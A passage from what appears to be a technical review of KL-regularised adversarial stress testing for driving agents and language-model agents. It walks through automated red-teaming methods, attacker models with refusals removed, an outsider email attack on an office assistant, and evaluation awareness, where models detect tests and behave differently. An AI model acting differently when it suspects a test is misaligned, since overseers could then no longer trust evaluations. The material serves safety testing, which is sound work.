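A classifier's accuracy needs a baseline, because tilted scenarios are supposed to differ from the logs. The detection-error calculation shows that if P matched reality, no classifier could exceed 70% accuracy on single sessions at τ = 0.2, given equal numbers of tilted and logged sessions. Accuracy of 85% on sessions the classifier hasn't seen therefore reveals a flaw in P. Comparing untilted draws from P with the logs is simpler, because the expected accuracy is 50% if P matches reality. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that P is realistic, since the classifier may just be poor.

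Unusually high likelihoods under the second model are as suspicious as low ones. Language models tend to assign high likelihood to repetitive text, so a conversation of identical messages may score as very plausible under both models. Training the second model on different data from the first helps.

Rules for excluding unfair failures are easiest to write where physics applies. Liu and colleagues used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to model scenarios in which another car cuts in. They calculated the minimum braking needed to avoid a crash and left out cases that needed harder braking than any human driver had managed in such situations. An office assistant needs procedural rules instead. A tool may answer only requests that the assistant has sent, and the information needed to avoid the failure must be somewhere the assistant can look. Testers should write these rules before they see the results,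 or they may be tempted to exclude embarrassing failures as unfair.

Some scenarios can also be staged in reality. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recreated two generated scenarios on a closed road and ran each 15 times. In one, the test car reacted too late in 73% of runs to a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstruction. In the other, it failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 60% of runs. These results are good evidence that the failures weren't artefacts of the simulator, but they don't show how often such situations arise on real roads.

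Human raters should see real and generated scenarios mixed, without labels. The real ones are a control, because people often find genuine office email bizarre. If raters reject 15% of the real scenarios and 20% of the generated ones, the generator has only a small problem. People are much better at judging whether something could happen than whether it happens once in a thousand sessions or once in a million, so their ratings can't replace counts from logs.

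When a check shows that a class is impossible, the tester has to remove it from P, not just from the test, then rescale the remaining probabilities and recompute the tilt. If the contrived class were impossible, Assistant A's soft worst-case loss at τ = 0.2 would fall from 0.166 to 0.153.

### What to report

A reader needs enough information to recompute the result and to disagree with the tester's choices. A report should state:

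- P, including the source and date of the data, the share of any broad component, and the rules for excluding scenarios.
- L, including the score for each kind of harm, any cap, the number of attempts per scenario, and the judge's measured error rate on ordinary sessions.
- τ or δ, with the reason for the value and whether the tester chose it before seeing the results. A budget should specify whether it applies to a step, a session or a longer period.
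- The KL divergence that the sampler actually achieved, which may differ from the target, and how the tester estimated it.
- The number of agent runs and the effective sample size. For Assistant A at τ = 0.2, 1,000 draws from P are worth about 114 for estimating results under the tilt, and 1,000 draws from the tilt are worth about 607 for estimating results under P.
- The curve of expected loss against divergence, starting from the average under P, with error bars. Assistants A and B cross at about 0.10 nats, which no single point would reveal.
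- A random sample of scenarios from the test, with the agent's responses and scores, as well as the worst ones. If the tester picks only striking examples, readers can't judge how realistic the test was.

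## Application to driving agents

Driving suits a KL-regularised adversary because a model trained on large collections of recorded traffic can serve as the reference distribution, and a simulator can score each drive automatically. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (March 2026, since revised) combines these parts in a method called ADV-0. ADV-0 aims to train better driving agents, but each round of training also stress-tests the current agent.

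### How ADV-0 works

The scenarios are 500 nine-second recordings of city traffic, selected from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for their complicated interactions. MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator, replays them. The car under test senses its surroundings with 30 simulated laser beams and controls its steering, throttle and brakes. The adversary controls one other vehicle.

A scenario consists of the recorded situation (the road and the initial traffic) and the path that the other vehicle takes through it. The reference distribution for the path comes from DenseTNT, a neural network that predicts where vehicles will go. The loss is the negative of the driver's return. The driver earns one point per metre of progress, a small bonus for speed and 10 points for reaching its destination. It loses 10 points for colliding or leaving the road.

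With these weights, a driver blocked 20 metres short of its destination loses at least 30 points, three times the collision penalty, because it also misses the 10 points for arriving. A driver loses far more points by crashing in the first second than by crashing at the end, because it forfeits the rest of the route. The collision penalty is the same for a scrape and a fatal impact.

The adversary tilts only the distribution of paths and leaves the mix of recorded situations unchanged. Suppose half the situations are at a junction, where 10% of paths cause a crash, and half are on an open road, where 0.1% do. With a pass/fail loss and τ = 0.2, tilting only the paths causes a crash in 94% of the junction tests and 13% of the open-road tests, or 54% overall. The full Gibbs tilt would also raise the junction's share of tests from 50% to 93%, and 89% of all tests would end in a crash. Keeping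 the recorded mix makes the results easier to interpret, but a tester who wants the worst plausible mix has to tilt the situations too.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a recorded situation and have the generator propose 32 paths for the other vehicle.
2. Estimate the driver's return against each path by laying it over the driver's most recent drives in that situation, up to five of them.
3. Pick one path at random, with probability proportional to exp(−estimated return/τ), where τ = 0.1.
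4. Run the driver against that path in the simulator and train it on the result.
5. After every five updates of the driver, update the generator on pairs of paths, so that the path with the lower estimated return becomes more likely.

The estimate in step 2 is crude. The earlier drive is already fixed, so every path that misses the car gets the same estimate, even one that would make a real driver swerve off the road.

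Step 3 does not account for each path's probability under the generator. That is correct if the 32 paths are independent random draws. However, the published settings list 32 trajectory "modes" and a threshold for suppressing near-duplicates, which suggests that the generator returns distinct paths, each with a probability. If so, the weights should include those probabilities, because otherwise a rare path has the same chance of being selected as a common one with the same estimated return.

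### Collisions and realism

The researchers first tested the attacks on a driver trained on the recorded traffic with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared ADV-0 with two methods that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023. One, CAT, resamples paths from the same pretrained generator and chooses the one most likely to hit the car. The other is a hand-written heuristic that fits a smooth curve across the car's path.

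| Path of the other vehicle | Collisions | Driver's average return |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 16.8% | 51.7 |
| Pretrained generator alone | 12.5% | 52.1 |
| Pretrained generator, resampled by estimated return | 36.3% | 42.0 |
| ADV-0 with preference updates | 40.7% | 39.1 |
| CAT | 36.8% | 42.3 |
| Heuristic | 69.6% | 24.9 |

These tests used the zero-temperature limit, so the adversary always took the path with the worst estimated return of the 32. The figures therefore measure worst-of-n testing and might differ for a tilt at τ = 0.1. If the paths are independent draws, the KL divergence of the selected path's distribution from the generator's is at most 2.5 nats. Selection accounts for 24 of the 28 points by which collisions rose, and the preference updates account for the other four. CAT did about as well as resampling by return, so changing the loss made almost no difference to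 the number of collisions.

The driver was also weak. It crashed in a sixth of the nine-second recordings with no adversary, which an ordinary test on a hundred recordings would have revealed. Against a driver that fails once in 100,000 scenarios, usually none of the 32 proposals would cause a crash, so their estimates would be equal and step 3 would pick one at random. The experiments don't show whether ADV-0 would find failures in such a driver.

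The heuristic causes by far the most collisions, but nothing constrains it to resemble real traffic. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a rival generator called SAGE, reports that methods that search aggressively for collisions can produce vehicles that spin in place or make impossible turns. The ADV-0 paper borrows SAGE's realism penalty, which is higher for paths that are physically implausible or look unlike normal driving. Its tables give the penalty for four ways of choosing among 32 paths, tested on drivers at several stages of training, but not for the heuristic.

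| How the adversary chose the path | Crashes | Other failures | Driver's return | Realism penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 31% | 7% | 43.2 | 9.8 |
| By collision only | 57% | 8% | 34.6 | 12.0 |
| By estimated return | 51% | 21% | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| By true return, after running all 32 | 54% | 23% | 27.6 | 11.5 |

Choosing by estimated return causes slightly fewer crashes than choosing by collision alone, but many more failures of other kinds, such as stalling at an intersection or leaving the lane. Its paths are also slightly more realistic, though their realism penalty is 16% higher than with a random choice. It is hard to say whether that increase is large, because the table has no realism score for recorded human driving. It has none for the heuristic either, so the heuristic's 29-point lead in collisions can't be weighed against any loss of realism. A tester who wants to claim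 that an adversary is plausible should report both scores.

A realistic crash scenario doesn't by itself show why the driving agent failed. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that two scenarios with the same loss can expose different weaknesses, such as noticing another car too late or accelerating with too much confidence. Its system examines which parts of the image the driving network relied on and how uncertain the network was. A vision-language model then diagnoses the failure, and a language model writes new scenarios to target it. Its adversary has no KL penalty, but a tester could apply the same diagnosis to failures drawn from a tilted distribution.

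### What the temperature controls

If step 3 uses returns as they stand, a temperature of 0.1 is very low. One metre of lost progress makes a path exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely. A choice among 32 paths can diverge from a uniform choice by at most log 32, or about 3.5 nats. At 0.1 points per nat, the adversary's penalty is at most 0.35 points, while the driver's return is usually around 40 or 50. The KL penalty therefore barely constrains the adversary in this step. The main constraint is that the adversary can choose only from 32 paths proposed by a traffic model.

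Much the same applies to the preference updates, which use a coefficient of 0.05. The method accepts only pairs whose estimated returns differ by more than 5 points. For such a pair, the exact Gibbs tilt at that temperature would raise the worse path's log-probability relative to the other's by at least 100 nats. The researchers report a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps, without defining it. If it means the divergence from the pretrained generator, training stopped far short of the tilt, and the small learning rate restrained the generator more than the KL penalty did.

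The researchers also trained drivers at several sampling temperatures, and τ = 0.1 gave the best results. Drivers did worse as τ approached zero. The researchers suggest this was probably because an overly aggressive adversary overwhelmed them early in training. At τ = 5, the adversary no longer exposed weaknesses consistently, and training resembled random variation of the traffic.

This pattern is plausible, and QARL's results on simulated robots also favoured an adversary that starts out weak. But the temperatures are hard to reconcile with raw returns. At τ = 5, a path that lowers the driver's return by 20 points would still be 55 times as likely as a harmless one, so the choice would be far from random. At τ = 0.1, the choice would be almost the same as at τ = 0. The code may rescale the returns first, although the paper describes no such step. Anyone who borrows the value 0.1 would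 need to check the scale of their own losses, or let the temperature adapt to them, as RAPO does. The best temperature for training a driver may also differ from the best one for evaluating it.

### Training drivers against the adversary

In the main experiment, drivers were trained on 400 of the recordings with six reinforcement learning algorithms, five times each. They were then tested on the other 100, with and without attacks. The table gives the percentage of test episodes that ended in a crash, averaged over the six algorithms.

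| Traffic in training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Heuristic attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 32.0% |
| Heuristic | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 without preference updates | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 25.8% |
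| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 24.0% |

ADV-0 reduced crashes in every test, including the one with no adversary. Its drivers completed 71% of their routes on average, compared with 64% for drivers trained only on recorded traffic, so they didn't avoid crashes by standing still.

Drivers trained with ADV-0 crashed less under the heuristic's attacks than drivers trained on the heuristic (21.7% against 27.9%). The heuristic was the most destructive adversary, but training on it gave drivers less protection, even against its own attacks. This is some of the paper's best evidence for keeping an adversary close to real traffic, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

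The full method had a lower average crash rate than CAT with all six algorithms. The preference updates had a smaller, less even benefit. They cut the average crash rate by 1.8 percentage points, but more than half of that came from one algorithm, TD3, whose rate fell from 31.4% to 25.5%. The average reduction for the other five was one point. The updates also lengthened training from 4.5 to 5.9 hours on two GPUs, so a team with little computing power could reasonably leave them out.

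If the generator learns, it apparently has to keep learning. In a separate TD3 experiment, the researchers tuned a generator once against the untrained driver and then froze it. Drivers trained against this frozen adversary crashed in 37.8% of tests, compared with 34.4% for drivers trained without one.

The heuristic's results are hard to interpret because its ranking against ADV-0 reversed between two sets of tests. In the first, the heuristic caused collisions in 69.6% of scenarios and ADV-0 in 40.7%. In the second, drivers trained the same way, with PPO on recorded traffic, crashed in 38.1% of tests under the heuristic and 42.0% under ADV-0. The two sets used different scenarios, but the paper doesn't explain the reversal.

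The researchers also looked for dangerous moments in 500 further recordings, for instance where two road users came within 0.4 seconds of a collision. When the surrounding traffic could react, drivers trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of episodes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for those trained on recorded traffic. Near misses exclude collisions, and the results for these recordings include no crash rates, so a driver could improve its score by crashing. The share of time in which the driver would have had to brake harder than 6 m/s² to avoid a collision is less open to this objection. It was 34% with ADV-0, 45% with CAT and 70% with recorded traffic. The situations were real, but the drives took place in the simulator.

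Two planners trained to imitate human drivers also improved after fine-tuning. The crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART. The comparison had no control group fine-tuned on ordinary traffic, so part of the gain may come from the added reward for safe driving rather than the adversary.

### The theorems and the implementation

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves that the driver and the adversary converge to a unique equilibrium if each solves its own problem exactly. In the theorem's game, the adversary picks a new distribution at every time step and incurs a KL penalty each time. This penalty is added to the driver's reward, so the driver benefits from reaching states where attacking it incurs a large penalty. In the implementation, however, the adversary picks one path for the whole episode, and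 the driver's reward omits the KL penalty.

The paper acknowledges this omission and calls it intentional. With one path per episode, the omission is harmless because, while the generator stays fixed, its divergence from P is the same whatever the driver does, so including it wouldn't change how the driver should drive. In the theorem's step-by-step game, however, the driver's actions determine which states it visits and therefore which penalties the adversary incurs. Because the theorem concerns a different game from ADV-0's, the evidence that training is stable has to come from experiments. None of five training runs diverged in two million steps.

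A second theorem gives a lower bound on the driver's return in the real world:

real return ≥ return against the adversary − (γ√2 / (1 − γ)) · V_max · √KL

V_max is the largest possible return, KL is the generator's average divergence from the pretrained model, and γ is the per-step discount factor. ADV-0 uses γ = 0.99, which makes the factor γ√2/(1 − γ) equal to 140. If returns lie between zero and V_max, the right-hand side is zero or negative whenever the divergence exceeds about 0.00005 nats, so the theorem guarantees nothing. At 0.27 nats, the penalty is 73 times V_max. A companion theorem about safety violations also guarantees nothing above the 0.00005-nat threshold.

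Much of this looseness comes from allowing the adversary to interfere at every step. It actually chooses one path per episode, so Pinsker's inequality applies to the whole episode. At 0.27 nats, the average return can then change by at most 37% of the range of returns. But the driver trains on paths selected from sets of 32, and neither bound includes the divergence this selection adds. Taking the worst of 32 can shift up to 87% of the probability, so even the tighter bound would guarantee little if it accounted for selection.

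The researchers state that the theorem covers any real distribution within the trust region around P, but the proof also assumes that P matches reality. If it did, the penalty would be unnecessary, because an adversary that lowers the driver's average return already makes training harder than the real world. The theorem would be useful where real traffic differs from P, but a valid version would need another penalty for that difference. The guarantee over a KL budget does cover any real distribution within the budget, but it needs the exact worst case, which a trained generator doesn't provide.

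Combining the two ways of tilting also tilts the paths twice, because step 3 resamples them from a generator that step 5 has already tilted. Exponential weights multiply, so if the generator were an exact tilt at temperature τ, resampling at the same τ would produce a tilt at τ/2. With the published values of 0.05 and 0.1, the combined temperature would be 0.033. A tester can correct for this by multiplying each path's weight by its probability under P and dividing by its probability under the current generator.

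The paper's appendix describes the procedure as resampling from a finite set and then fitting the generator, rather than exact importance sampling from P. It presents the theory as the reason for the objective and the implementation as a tractable way to pursue it. The paper also argues that the estimated returns only need to rank paths correctly. That is reasonable for step 5, which uses only the order of the paths once a pair has passed the filter, but not for step 3, where the weights depend on the size of the differences. The paper calls the assumption about P strong but necessary for simulation based on recorded data, and limits its claims to events that are plausible under the pretrained generator.

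### SAGE and the balance between adversity and realism

An ADV-0 generator's degree of aggression is fixed after training. SAGE (Nie et al., September 2025) lets the user adjust its generator's aggression at test time without retraining. Nie and colleagues note that a stress test may call for extreme scenarios, while challenging but realistic ones work better for training a driving agent.

SAGE also starts from a pretrained traffic model and learns from pairs of paths. It ranks any proposed path that obeys the map above any that doesn't. If both paths obey the map, the one with the higher score wins, provided the gap exceeds a margin. The score is a weighted measure of the threat the path poses to the car, minus a weighted realism penalty. Treating the map as a precondition prevents the model from driving through a building to make an attack more dangerous.

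Nie and colleagues train two versions of the model. One puts most of the weight on threat, and the other puts most of it on realism. At test time the user chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, and SAGE averages the parameters of the two networks:

θ = (1 − λ) · θ_realistic + λ · θ_adversarial

The blended network proposes several paths, and SAGE keeps the one that scores best under the user's own weighting of threat and realism.

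The Gibbs formula explains why blending could work. If each version were an exact tilt of the same P at the same temperature, averaging their log-probabilities and normalising would give the exact tilt for the averaged score. For example, if one version put a weight of 0.2 on threat and the other 0.8, raising λ from 0 to 1 would move the weight smoothly from the first value to the second. Averaging the networks' parameters only approximates this, and the approximation should be best when fine-tuning has changed the networks little.

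The user's setting, λ, changes the loss but not the temperature, so a given λ doesn't correspond to a fixed KL divergence from real traffic. Choosing the best of several paths increases the divergence further. A tester who uses SAGE should therefore measure the divergence at each setting, especially when λ is outside the range from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues suggest such values for very extreme tests, but there the blend extrapolates beyond the two trained versions.

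The SAGE paper reports that SAGE produced the most realistic scenarios of the methods compared, with competitive levels of threat. In ADV-0's experiments, SAGE caused collisions in 35.4% of tests against the trained driver, close to CAT's 36.8%. When used to train drivers, SAGE gradually raises both λ and the frequency of attacks, so the driver meets mild attacks first.

### OMEGA and a KL limit at every step

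*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) imposes the KL limit during scene generation. Its method, OMEGA, uses an existing diffusion model, which turns random noise into a traffic scene by removing the noise over many steps. At each step, the model predicts the finished scene and samples the next, slightly cleaner version from a normal distribution whose mean depends partly on that prediction.

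OMEGA adjusts the guess before each draw, looking for a scene that has a higher reward, for instance for smooth motion, and satisfies rules such as avoiding collisions and staying within road boundaries. It subtracts a KL penalty from the reward and also sets a hard limit κ on the divergence of each step. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². The limit therefore allows the mean to move by at most σ√(2κ), which is 0.45σ when κ = 0.1. Early steps have more noise, so they allow large changes to the scene, while late steps allow only small corrections.

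If the reward is linear, moving the mean in this way produces exactly the Gibbs tilt, as in the Esscher transform of a normal distribution. For other rewards, the Gibbs tilt would also change the distribution's shape, which OMEGA doesn't do.

The per-step limits also add up to a limit on how far the distribution over whole scenes can diverge from that of the same sampler without guidance. With fifty steps and κ = 0.1, the KL divergence would be at most 5 nats. ADV-0 has no such cap on its generator.

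OMEGA raised the share of physically and behaviourally valid scenes from 32.35% to 72.27% in free generation, and from 11% to 80% when vehicles had to reach specified goals. About two thirds of the unguided model's freely generated scenes were invalid, so closeness to that model is poor evidence of realism. OMEGA has to depart from it to produce better scenes, and by the data-processing inequality, the improvement in free generation alone requires a KL divergence from it of at least 0.33 nats. Realism here comes largely from the explicit rules, while the KL limit keeps the scenes from collapsing into a few patterns.

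Li and colleagues generate attacks through a game between a simulated driver, which tries to drive naturally and safely, and an attacker, which predicts how that driver will react to an impending collision and tries to disturb it as much as possible. Scenes from this game contained five times as many frames in which a collision was less than three seconds away, while remaining realistic overall. Three seconds is a much looser threshold than the 0.4 seconds ADV-0 used to find dangerous recordings.

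Both players in OMEGA's game are part of the generated scene, so the attacks target a typical driver and may miss the weaknesses of the system being tested. Using that system's own loss as the reward would fix this, but OMEGA needs a differentiable reward, which most simulators don't supply. ADV-0 needs only an estimate of the return for each path, so a tester can use it without knowing how the driving system works internally.

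## Application to language-model agents

A language-model adversary writes text, whereas a driving adversary steers another car. No law of physics keeps text plausible, so the test relies more on the reference distribution to do so. The parts of a test carry over as follows.

| Part | Test of a chat model | Test of an agent with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario, x | a prompt, or the user's side of a conversation | the request, the mailbox and whatever the tools return |
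| Reference, P | usually a pretrained language model | logs, simulated users and simulated tools |
| Loss, L(x) | a judge's score for the reply | the harm done by the end of the session |

### Fluent text and real text

A pretrained language model is a convenient reference distribution P because it assigns an explicit probability to any text, so the tester can calculate log(Q(x)/P(x)) for each scenario that a trained attacker writes. But this probability only measures how well the text fits the model's training data, given the prompt, and may not reflect how likely the agent is to encounter that text in use. For example, real office mail contains forwarded threads, half-finished sentences and pasted tables, and real tools return error codes and truncated lists.

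Suppose a truncated tool reply appears in one real session in 100, but the language model gives it a probability of one in a million. The adversary's penalty for using it is then 9.2 nats too high. At τ = 0.2 that is 1.84 units of loss, more than the full range of a loss scaled from 0 to 1, so the test will almost never include a problem that users meet every day. If the model instead gives too much probability to fluent, polite requests that no employee would write, the adversary can send them with almost no penalty.

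Logs correct the frequencies of the uses they record, but if a new assistant asks "Which folder do you mean?" and the old one didn't, the log contains no reply. A language model playing the user can supply one, and a tester can give the model a goal and a manner taken from a logged session. The tester then needs to check the simulated user against the logs, for instance by comparing how long the messages are and how often users change their minds.

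### From readable prompts to varied ones

The KL penalty entered this field as a way to stop attack prompts from turning into gibberish, which is a much weaker aim than making them match what users send. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws, and early automated versions trained one language model to write prompts that drew toxic replies from another. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, started from that objective, with a KL penalty that kept the attacker close to the pretrained model GPT-2.

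The attacker tended to repeat a few prompts that worked. A larger KL penalty gave more variety but far fewer successes, because it held the attacker close to a model that was bad at attacking. The researchers therefore added two rewards, one for randomness (entropy) and one for prompts unlike those already tried. With these rewards, the attacker produced much more varied prompts and drew at least as many toxic replies as before.

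The entropy reward changes what the attacker is sampling from. With a KL price of τ and a reward of η per nat of entropy, and leaving the novelty reward aside, the best distribution is

Q\*(x) ∝ P(x)^(τ/(τ+η)) · exp( L(x)/(τ+η) )

Adding an entropy reward with weight η raises the temperature from τ to τ + η and flattens the reference distribution P. If η equals τ, the tilt is applied to the square root of P, so a prompt that is a million times rarer than another under P starts out only a thousand times rarer. A tester who adds this reward and still describes the result as a tilt of P overstates how plausible the scenarios are.

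Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, keep the ordinary Gibbs tilt as their target. Their loss is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply is harmful, averaged over the model's replies before taking the exponential. They want samples from the tilt because they use the prompts to train the model to refuse, and a model trained on only one kind of attack remains vulnerable to other kinds.

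Their training method, which earlier work on generative flow networks (GFlowNets) supplied, minimises

( log G(x) + log Z − log P(x) − L(x)/τ )²

where G is the attacker and Z is a number that the method learns along the way. The bracket is zero for every prompt only if G is the Gibbs tilt. The formula works for prompts from any source, so the attacker can keep learning from old successes.

In practice the GFlowNet attacker still collapsed, repeatedly producing rewordings of one privacy question. To fix this, Yun and colleagues periodically train the victim model to refuse every successful prompt found so far, reset the attacker to P, and start again. The easy attacks no longer work, so the attacker has to find different ones.

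The tests used four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of attacks that the models withstood after training on the collected prompts, averaged over the four models and several kinds of attacker.

| Source of the training prompts | Attacks withstood |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
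| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model hardened with GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model hardened with Active Attacks prompts. Active Attacks used about 6% more computation than GFlowNet. The scores come from an automatic classifier of the kind that also supplied the reward, so prompts that only exploit the classifier's errors count as successes.

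For a stress test, the pooled prompts are a useful catalogue of failures but give little information about how common each one is, because the pool mixes samples from rounds that each tilt against a different, partly repaired model. A lopsided sample isn't always a fault. If most of a model's failures under P concern privacy, an exact tilt will mostly return privacy questions. Yun and colleagues' results show that the earlier attacker missed failures that mattered for training, which is a good reason to change the target when the aim is repair.

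### When the attacker and the defender both learn

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, a method that trains an attacker and a defender together. The attacker rewrites a seed request, which is either harmful or benign, and the defender sees only the rewritten version. The defender should help with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. Each model maximises its own reward minus a KL penalty for departing from its own reference model.

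Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. They don't make the game zero-sum because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection, and they consider that too easy. An office assistant's loss could also cover both kinds of mistake, with one score for carrying out something it should have questioned and another for refusing ordinary work.

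When the defender is held fixed, the attacker's best distribution is still a Gibbs tilt, whatever the defender's reward. As in ADV-0, the tilt applies within each seed and does not change the mix of seeds. A KL penalty only keeps the text readable, so a second judge checks that the rewritten request keeps the seed's meaning.

The reference P here is far from a model of users. The standard Llama 3.1 refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a copy with its refusals removed as the attacker. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but it means that a small divergence from P is no evidence of what an ordinary person would type.

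Paulus and colleagues argue that the game has a unique equilibrium because the defender's problem doesn't depend on the attacker. That holds if the defender can condition on the seed behind each request, as their formula for its best policy does. But the actual defender receives only the text. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a benign seed, the defender's best reply depends on how often the attacker produces that wording from each. The argument therefore fails for ambiguous requests, which are the ones the attacker aims to produce.

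The rewards come from a judge that compares two outcomes and picks the better one, since language models are poor at giving consistent numerical scores. As with ADV-0's training pairs, the KL coefficient no longer sets the temperature if the judge always gives the same verdict on a pair. Paulus and colleagues report that their defender is more helpful and harder to attack than those from earlier methods, and that their attacker also works against other models.

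### Language models that plan

Chakraborty and colleagues study language-model drivers by changing their prompts in two ways. Some changes affect only the phrasing, such as an instruction to drive cautiously or aggressively, and others imitate faulty sensors. The actual traffic stays the same, so any change in the decision comes from the description.

One version of their loss is inconsistency, measured as the entropy of five decisions on the same prompt. The table gives the share of prompts, across 20 highway situations, that produced more than two different actions. The full search covered nearly all possible prompts, and the partial search covered about a quarter.

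| Model | Full search | Partial search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 64% |
| Dolphin 3.0 8B | 53% | 54% |
| Qwen 3.0 8B | 24% | 18% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search can stand in for a full one. The search also seems not to have been very selective, since unstable prompts were about as common among the prompts it covered as among all prompts. A random quarter of the prompts might have done as well on this measure, though the search was maximising entropy rather than the number of unstable prompts.

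Inconsistency is also an incomplete loss, because it is zero for a driver that chooses the same fatal action five times. The researchers therefore ran a second version that selects prompts for low driving reward. These prompts could make Qwen crash in later drives, but not reliably, because those drives often differed from the 20 situations used in the search.

Because the adversary's reward ignores probability, the search treats all sensor failures as equally plausible, and Chakraborty and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when some sensors fail less often than others. A KL penalty would account for these differences automatically. Suppose each of the four measurements (position, speed, acceleration and lane) is missing 1% of the time, independently, and having any of them missing raises the loss from 0 to 1. At τ = 0.2, prompts missing one particular measurement would be 1.5 times as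 common in the test as complete ones. Prompts missing three particular measurements would be over 6,000 times rarer than complete ones, although they raise the loss by the same amount as prompts missing one.

### Ordinary users and determined attackers

The case against the penalty is that it keeps the search away from the attacks that matter most. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PISmith* that a general-purpose language model is a poor anchor for an attacker when successful attacks are rare, and they keep only an entropy term. Dropping the anchor sets the exponent on P to zero in the formula for the entropy reward. The search can still find failures, but it gives no information about how plausible they are.

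In the Microsoft Research paper *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had language-model agents haggle over coffee beans. The seller had ten beans that it valued at $4 each, so any sale below that price was a loss. The buyer had $30 and valued the beans at $8 each. When the researchers first asked a model for negotiating tactics, it produced textbook ones. They then gave it 2,500 Wikipedia articles, some on relevant subjects such as negotiation and others on seemingly irrelevant ones such as Soviet history, and asked for tactics inspired by each. This produced about 30,000 strategies. In one, the buyer claimed that an international treaty capped the price.

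When GPT-5 played itself 1,000 times without these strategies, the seller never sold at a loss. Against buyers that used them, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost money in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. The difference for GPT-5 is unlikely to be chance, because if its true loss rate without the strategies were also 0.5%, it would get through 1,000 games without a loss less than 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training covers the tricks that work on people, and that these strategies would work on almost nobody.

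The Wikipedia articles act as a broad distribution mixed into a narrow P. They lead to strategies that the plain model would almost never produce. But the 0.5% loss rate is an average over the whole pool of strategies, so it describes neither ordinary trade nor a serious attack. Huang and colleagues warn about agents losing money on one transaction in 200, but that rate would require every buyer to try something odd. If only one buyer in 1,000 did, the rate would be one in 200,000. A determined buyer would keep using whatever worked. If 1% of the strategies caused all of GPT-5's losses, a buyer who used only those would succeed half the time.

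Much of the disagreement about the penalty goes away once the tester says which of these situations the test is about.

| | Failures in ordinary use | Failures under a determined attacker |
|---|---|---|
| What P describes | what users and tools send, from logs or calibrated simulators | what this attacker is able to write and where |
| Role of the KL penalty | part of the claim, because frequency matters | an aid to the search, which the tester can weaken or drop |
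| What the result supports | a bound on average loss if use changes by a stated amount | evidence that an attack exists and how hard it was to find |

A KL budget can still be useful for modelling an attacker if it represents effort. By the worst-of-n bound, an attacker who tries ten messages drawn from P and keeps the most effective one stays within about 1.4 nats of P, and one who tries 1,000 stays within about 5.9 nats. These figures describe an unskilled attacker, because one who learns from each failure will get further with the same number of tries.

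Many real attacks combine the two situations. An outsider can write one email, a, to the assistant's owner but has no control over the rest of the mailbox, u. The tester should then apply the penalty to the mailbox and leave the email free. If the outsider can't see the mailbox, the result is

max over a of τ · log E_P[ exp(L(u, a)/τ) ]

where the average is over mailboxes. If the outsider can read the mailbox first, the maximum moves inside the exponential. Take two equally common kinds of mailbox and two emails, each of which does full damage in one kind and none in the other. At τ = 0.2, the attacker who writes blind scores 0.863, and the one who reads first scores 1. No log of ordinary mail could settle which attacker to assume, because that depends on who has access.

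### Agents that recognise a test

Plausibility also matters for a reason that has no counterpart in a bank's stress test. A language model may detect that a scenario is artificial, an ability researchers call **evaluation awareness**, and behave differently as a result. The test then no longer measures the loss that the same scenario would cause in deployment.

Suppose the assistant from the four-class example recognises half the tool failures as tests and handles those carefully, with a loss of 0.10 instead of 0.70. The tester then measures an average loss of 0.40 on tool failures. At τ = 0.2, the soft worst-case loss falls from 0.166 to 0.118, and the share of tool failures in the test drops from 27.5% to 7.8%. The adversary gives more weight to scenarios with higher measured loss, so it gives less weight to those where recognising the test masks the assistant's weakness. If recognising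 a test instead makes an agent behave worse, the adversary will give more weight to scenarios that look artificial.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. The probability that a model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real transcript ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between evaluation and deployment in all six open-weight models it examined.

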